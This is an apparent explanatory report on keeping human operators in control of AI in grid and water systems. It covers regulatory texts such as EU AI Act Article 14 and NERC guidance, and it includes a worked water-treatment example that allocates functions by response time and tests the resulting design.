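Latency is an odd reason for adding a person, because an AI that is already too slow for a loop becomes slower when it has to wait for an operator. The advice makes sense if companies take it to mean that they should use AI only in loops with enough time for both the AI and the operator, while conventional controls continue to run the fast ones. It is less convincing for small trained models that can run within milliseconds, where safety is the better reason for adding a person.

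The agencies also recognise that a problem can escalate before operators are aware of it. Where AI is changing a controller's logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state as triggers to bring in a person. They want companies to set thresholds at which the equipment reverts to non-AI control, and to negotiate contracts that let operators disable AI features. Most of these measures still work when the control loop is too fast for a person to approve each action.

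NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations comes closer to a true approval rule, as it calls for operators to have the final input on actions that AI generates. That is reasonable for control room tools that suggest switching or dispatch, but a white paper doesn't bind grid companies as NERC's reliability standards do.

### The European Union's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act does bind companies. Its Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As the European Commission's *Article 14* summarises it, their design must allow people to oversee them in operation, with measures proportional to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the list of things that the overseers must be able to do. They include:

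- staying aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output
- interpreting the output correctly
- deciding in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupting the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the EU AI Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. They add that oversight measures can include built-in constraints that the system can't override, which is a fair description of authorising actions in advance. An AI-generated summary on *Art. 14 AI Act*, a page by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, describes "human in the loop" as a binding design requirement. This is misleading if the phrase means that a person must approve each action.

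The Act has something like an approval rule for AI that identifies people remotely, for instance from camera images, but not for AI that controls infrastructure. Under that rule, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this category. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the company using the AI must also have been designated a critical entity by its government. A small water company without that designation could use the same system without it falling into this category.

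In the draft's examples, AI that looks for anomalies in grid stability data and an AI pressure sensor in a water system are both high-risk. AI that forecasts demand to optimise a grid is not high-risk, as long as other systems handle safety. The category therefore depends on the AI's job, not on whether it acts alone. An anomaly detector that only alerts an operator can be high-risk. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, notes that involving a person doesn't take a system out of the class.

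SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that an AI system can also qualify as a safety component because its failure would endanger people or property, even if nobody intended it for safety. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as optimisation or convenience, but includes those whose failure would endanger health and safety. A voltage controller bought to save money could therefore still be covered. The Commission published its draft guidelines before this amendment, so the final guidelines may draw the line differently. They won't be binding, but in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day expects regulators to use them as a benchmark.

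The amendment did not change Article 14 but postponed the duties for infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that installs a learned controller in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duty for years. It isn't obvious whether retraining the controller would count as a significant design change.

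### Meeting these texts in a millisecond loop

Suppose a grid company wants a learned controller to disconnect customers within 100 milliseconds of a fault.

| Text | Legal force | Can the controller comply? | Form of handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, 2025 | Voluntary | Not with a person in the loop; arguably with tight limits and a non-AI fallback | Advance authorisation |
| NERC white paper, 2024 | Not binding | No, if operators must have the final input on each action | Approval, which only slower loops allow |
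| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Probably | Advance authorisation, override and return of control |

The company could try to satisfy NERC by having operators arm the controller every hour, as BPA's operators did with their remedial action scheme. The operator would have the last human input before the controller acted, but would be choosing what the controller may do without seeing the action it takes. This stretches the white paper's wording. It would be more honest to keep the AI out of that loop, or to argue openly that the recommendation shouldn't apply there.

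Article 14 fits better because it concerns oversight throughout the period the system is in use, which may be years, and doesn't require a decision on each output. An operator could decide not to use the controller before a storm, or reverse its output afterwards by reconnecting customers. The stop button could transfer control to the existing load-shedding relays, since a grid can't simply halt. But the operator can't disregard an individual output before it takes effect. The requirement for proportional measures probably allows this, but no court has tested that reading because the duties don't apply yet.

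Unlike UN Regulation 157, which covers self-driving cars, Article 14 doesn't set a response time. A company could therefore install a stop button, train its operators to use it and document both without working out whether anyone could press it in time. Regulators could address this by asking companies how long operators would have to stop each action the button is supposed to prevent.

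## A worked example of placing operators in a water system

A company needs a list of the jobs its system does, and who or what does each one, before it can work out how much time operators would have to stop each action. Engineers call dividing these jobs between people and machines "function allocation".

The best-known guide to dividing work between people and machines is more than 70 years old. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951) listed what people did better than the machines of the time, and what those machines did better than people.

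| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal and recalling the relevant part | Deduction, including calculation |
| Drawing general conclusions from examples | Doing many things at once |
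| Exercising judgement | |

Much of the left-hand column is out of date, since machines now recognise patterns and generalise from examples. Fitts and colleagues had warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. Nehemiah Jordan raised a deeper objection in *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems* (1963), arguing that if designers always give a job to whichever does it better, a person or a machine, they will automate every job they can describe precisely and leave people the rest. Jordan wanted designers to ask how people and machines could complement each other. The list also barely covers deadlines.

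The 1951 report's advice on monitoring has aged better. Fitts and colleagues thought people were poor at monitoring machines, and suggested that machines should generally monitor people. They pointed to the railways, where people kept traffic moving while equipment that was mostly automatic guarded against collisions.

### How the US nuclear regulator checks the division of work

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012) explains how the regulator's staff should review the tasks that a nuclear plant's designers assign to people. This edition is still current; O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) cite it in the NRC's latest guidelines on control room displays.

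Applicants start from the plant's goals, break them down into functions and choose a level of automation for each function. The manual names five:

- **Manual control:** a person does everything.
- **Shared operation:** some parts are automatic and others manual.
- **Operation by consent:** the automation takes control when a person tells it to, under close supervision.
- **Operation by exception:** the automation runs alone, except in predefined situations that need a person.
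- **Fully automatic control.**

Operation by consent resembles approval, and operation by exception resembles a takeover planned in advance. Good reasons to automate an action include a very short response time, constant repetition and a need for high precision. An action needed within seconds of a pump trip, for example, should probably be automatic. Good reasons to use a person include the need for judgement and to keep operators aware of what the plant is doing. Applicants also have to consider all of a person's tasks together, because tasks that are reasonable separately can interfere with one another.

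For important human actions, applicants then have to show that

time required + margin ≤ time available

This is the time-budget test with an explicit margin. The time available comes from an analysis of how the plant would behave in the accident. Applicants estimate the time required by breaking the response into steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and starting a pump, and must include the diagnosis. They may rely only on alarms and controls that would still work in that accident. If the response needs extra staff, the estimate must include the time to call them in.

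### An invented water system

Suppose a treatment works takes water from a river, adds chlorine and holds the water in a contact tank while the chlorine kills germs. Pumps then push it through a 5 km pipe to a hilltop tank that holds 2,000 m³. The pipe is half a metre wide and the water moves at 1 metre per second, so the pumps deliver about 700 m³ per hour. The town uses 400 m³ per hour. An AI scheduler decides when the pumps run, mostly to use cheap electricity. Two operators work by day and one at night.

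The fastest danger is a pressure surge. If a valve closes suddenly, a pressure wave travels along the pipe and back. Pothof and Karney, in *Guidelines for transient analysis in water transmission and distribution systems*, give a wave speed of about 1,000 metres per second for concrete or ductile iron. The return time is

T = 2 × length / wave speed = 2 × 5,000 / 1,000 = 10 seconds

If the flow stops within those 10 seconds, the pressure rises by the full amount:

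pressure rise = density × wave speed × change in speed = 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 pascals, or 1 MPa

A pressure rise of 1 MPa is about ten times atmospheric pressure. It would take a pipe rated for 1 MPa and running at 0.6 MPa up to 1.6 MPa, more than any of the standards that Pothof and Karney compare would allow. A power failure at the pumps first lowers the pressure, which can draw contaminated groundwater in through leaks.

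No operator can diagnose and prevent a surge in 10 seconds, so the protection has to be automatic. A surge vessel, which is partly full of air, can supply water to the pipe when the pumps stop and absorb the returning wave. Valves also have to close slowly. According to Pothof and Karney, a valve significantly slows the water during only 20 to 30% of its closing time, and that part should last several wave return times. If that part lasts 30 seconds and is a quarter of the closing time, the valve takes two minutes to close.

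The pump schedule is much less urgent. With the pumps off, a full tank lasts 2,000 / 400 = 5 hours, so a person can approve each schedule. But the tank isn't always full, and the company wants to keep 600 m³ for fires and breakdowns. The practical time budget is

(volume in the tank − reserve) / net outflow

This gives 3.5 hours from a full tank but only one hour from a half-full one. The AI should therefore submit each day's schedule the afternoon before. If nobody approves it, a simple fallback controller starts the pumps when the tank is half full and stops them at 90%.

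Chemical dosing comes between these two. Disinfection strength is the chlorine concentration multiplied by the contact time. *SCADA Alarms for Treatment Plants* (Hofeld and Nusrala, 2021) describes a works where water spent 29 minutes in contact with chlorine at 1.76 milligrams per litre (mg/L). The result was 51, but the cold water and other conditions required 58. With the same contact time, the works needed a chlorine concentration of 58 / 29 = 2.0 mg/L.

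Suppose the invented works also has 29 minutes of contact time and needs 2.0 mg/L of chlorine. Its first customers live next door, so if the dosing pump fails, untreated water reaches them after about 29 minutes. A chlorine meter at the outlet would raise the alarm only as that water left the works, with no time left to respond. The company therefore puts another meter directly after the dosing pump.

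This meter takes two minutes to detect the failure, and the slow valve needs two minutes to stop the flow. With a five-minute margin, the operator has 20 minutes to respond. If the median response is 8 minutes, with the same spread as in the earlier examples (σ = 0.8), the operator is late 13% of the time. The works therefore shuts down automatically if nobody has corrected the dose within 22 minutes of the failure. The untreated water stays in the contact tank, and the hilltop tank supplies the town.

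Someone then has to deal with that water before the works restarts. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Automatic Equipment*, a rule for public water supplies, similarly allows automatic shutdown as long as the restart is manual, with an exception for some groundwater plants.

| Function | Time budget | Form of handoff | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting surges | Under 10 s | Advance authorisation | The surge vessel and slow valves work anyway |
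| Correcting a dosing failure | 29 min, of which the operator has 20 | Takeover | The works stops itself |
| Restarting the works | Up to 5 h, depending on the tank | Return of control | The works stays off and the tank drains |
| Daily pump schedule | Up to 5 h, depending on the tank | Approval | The fallback controller runs the pumps |
| Small changes to an approved schedule | At least 1 h | Veto window of 15 min | The change goes ahead |

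### A failed sensor

Suppose the tank's level meter sticks at 80% while the pumps are off. The tank holds 1,600 m³ at that moment and will be empty in four hours. The AI postpones pumping because the tank looks full. The operator approves the new schedule because the screen shows 80%, and the fallback controller leaves the pumps off because it uses the same meter. The broken meter therefore defeats all three of the design's apparent layers of protection.

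A simple calculation can reveal the fault. In 15 minutes, 100 m³ leaves the tank, so the level should fall by five percentage points. If the flow meters show that much water leaving and the level reading doesn't change, the operator should get an alarm. The company also adds a separate float switch that starts the pumps at 40%, whatever the main meter reads.

The new chlorine meter could also stick, and then the operator would get no signal to take over. An alarm on the dosing pump itself helps in that case. Wisconsin's administrative code lists an alarm for chemical feeder failure separately from one for a dose outside the desired range.

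Wrong settings can do as much damage as broken meters. Hofeld and Nusrala describe a high-chlorine alarm set at 20 mg/L, five times the regulatory limit. At another plant, a test created a false spike of 8 units on a meter that measures cloudiness. The alarm worked, but the control system couldn't record anything above 1 unit. Creating a false reading at the sensor and following it to the screen can reveal errors that a check of the settings would miss.

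### A wrong AI schedule

Suppose the AI proposes running an extra pump during the two cheapest hours of the night. This would raise the flow by 25%, to 875 m³ per hour. The tank would fill quickly and the bill would fall, so the operator approves.

By increasing the flow, the AI has weakened disinfection and the automatic shutdown, although it changed neither directly. The faster flow cuts the contact time from 29 minutes to about 23, so chlorine at 2.0 mg/L now gives a disinfection value of 46, short of the required 58. If the dosing pump fails, untreated water reaches the first customers after 23 minutes, but the shutdown, designed for the slower flow, takes 24 minutes to stop it. The possible surge also rises to 1.25 MPa.

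An operator could have caught this with enough time and the right figures, but the approval screen showed only tank levels and costs. The company could add contact time to the screen. It should also limit the flow to 700 m³ per hour in the pump controller, outside the AI, so that the pumps can't exceed the limit even if someone approves a bad schedule. Engineers would set the maximum flow in advance, and operators would approve only the timing.

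### Several alarms at once

A water main bursts in the town, and the dosing pump fails soon afterwards. If the operator deals with the burst first and each problem takes a median of 8 minutes, the dosing response is late about 44% of the time. A late response ends in a shutdown while the burst is draining the tank faster than usual.

One improvement is to start a spare dosing pump automatically when both the chlorine meter and the dosing pump's alarm indicate a failure. If only one does, the fault may be in the meter, and an operator has to work out which is right. The screen should also sort alarms by decision deadline, which would put the dosing failure above a tank that has two hours left.

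The veto window needs a different default during an emergency. An operator dealing with a burst main won't read the AI's minor changes, so they would all go ahead unchecked. While a serious alarm is active, the approved schedule should stay in place.

A power failure can produce just as many alarms, but they are less urgent. When the pumps stop, the water in the contact tank stops too, so correcting a low chlorine dose can wait until the restart. The alarm system can suppress the low-dose alarm while there is no flow.

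### One operator at night

The night operator has to leave the control room to repair a dosing pump, which leaves nobody watching the screens. Calling in a colleague takes an hour, and only 20 minutes are available. At night, the works should therefore stop immediately if the spare dosing pump doesn't solve the problem. The operator can then call the colleague while the tank supplies the town.

This works only if there is enough water in the tank. The town uses 200 m³ per hour at night, so a full tank lasts 10 hours. But the AI usually fills the tank at night, when electricity is cheap, and may let it fall to half by 10 p.m. That leaves two hours before the town starts using the reserve. If the company requires the tank to be 80% full at 10 p.m., that rises to five hours. The company will then have to buy some electricity at the higher evening price, which is part of the cost of having only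 one operator on duty.

The day shift can approve the night's schedule before going home. Wisconsin's code also requires the company to name standby operators for periods when a plant runs unattended. A plant with one operator at night becomes unattended when that operator is repairing a pump.

| Function | First design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing failure | Takeover, with a shutdown as backup | A spare pump starts automatically; if the fault remains, takeover by day and immediate shutdown at night |
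| Maximum flow | Part of the schedule that operators approve | A fixed limit outside the AI |
| Low tank level | Fallback controller using the main meter | A separate float switch as well |
| Small schedule changes | Veto window at all times | Veto window by day, when no serious alarm is active |
| Night schedule | Approval at any hour | Approval before the day shift leaves |

Surge protection, the manual restart, and approval of the daily schedule stay the same. Most of the changes move a human decision earlier, when someone has time to think about it.

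### Timing real crews

The 8-minute median is a guess until the company times its own operators. For that, the company needs a simulator with the same delays as the real works and a mock-up of the dosing room, where part of the job takes place. Timing should run from the start of the fault, not the alarm, until the dose is back on target. A trial in which the operator never responds counts as late. Observers should also record what the operator thinks is wrong.

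The NRC's manual is useful here because it covers many of the ways a company could make its own test too easy. The participants should be ordinary operators who didn't help design the system and haven't taken part in earlier tests. The company shouldn't pick its best crews or train participants on the chosen faults. The people running the trials should be independent of the designers, and they should prepare answers for when an operator phones a colleague, since an improvised answer could give the fault away.

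The scenarios should include failed sensors, the smallest permitted crew, night work and a sudden rush of alarms after a long quiet period. One trial might put a single operator on duty at 3 a.m., with no alarms for an hour before the chlorine meter sticks. Each operator's first unexpected takeover matters most, because people respond faster after they have done it once.

The company should decide in advance what counts as failure. The NRC separates pass/fail measures from diagnostic ones, which help explain the results. Here, untreated water reaching a customer would be a failure, and the company would have to fix the cause before using the design. The number of automatic shutdowns would be diagnostic. A high number would suggest that the operators need more time, better screens or fewer other tasks.

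It takes about 60 trials without a late response to show that operators are probably late less than 5% of the time, by the same 3 / n rule as for learned controllers. Twenty trials with one crew are weaker evidence than one trial each with 20 crews. The measured response times provide more information than a count of late responses. For example, if the trials confirmed the 8-minute median but showed a wider spread (σ = 1.0), the estimated chance of being late would rise from 13% to 18%. The NRC advises leaving a further margin because performance may vary more in real events than in tests.

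The company should test the approval step separately by mixing bad schedules in with good ones. Some of the bad schedules should break a limit that the pump controller would enforce anyway, and others should have faults that only a person could catch, such as draining the tank before a planned repair.

The NRC wants plants to monitor performance, for example during simulator training, rather than repeat the full validation at regular intervals. It wants them to validate again when a modification changes people's tasks or makes them more demanding. An AI update can change operators' tasks without changing anything on the screen, because they have to look for different things if the new version makes different mistakes. The company can run both versions on data from the same past days and repeat the approval trials if the two versions produce very different schedules.

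An update to the AI can also affect the pipe. Pothof and Karney strongly recommend a new surge analysis after every modification to a system. They also consider flywheels, which make pumps slow down more gradually, a poor choice for pumps that start and stop often. If a new version of the AI doubles the number of pump starts to follow electricity prices, the surge protection may no longer suit the way the pumps run, even though the equipment is the same.

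A small water company can't afford a full set of trials after every update. The NRC's guidance for reviewing new types of reactor, *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, concentrates on the human actions that matter most for safety. The water company should therefore repeat the dosing trials first and spend less effort on schedule changes that could at worst raise the electricity bill.
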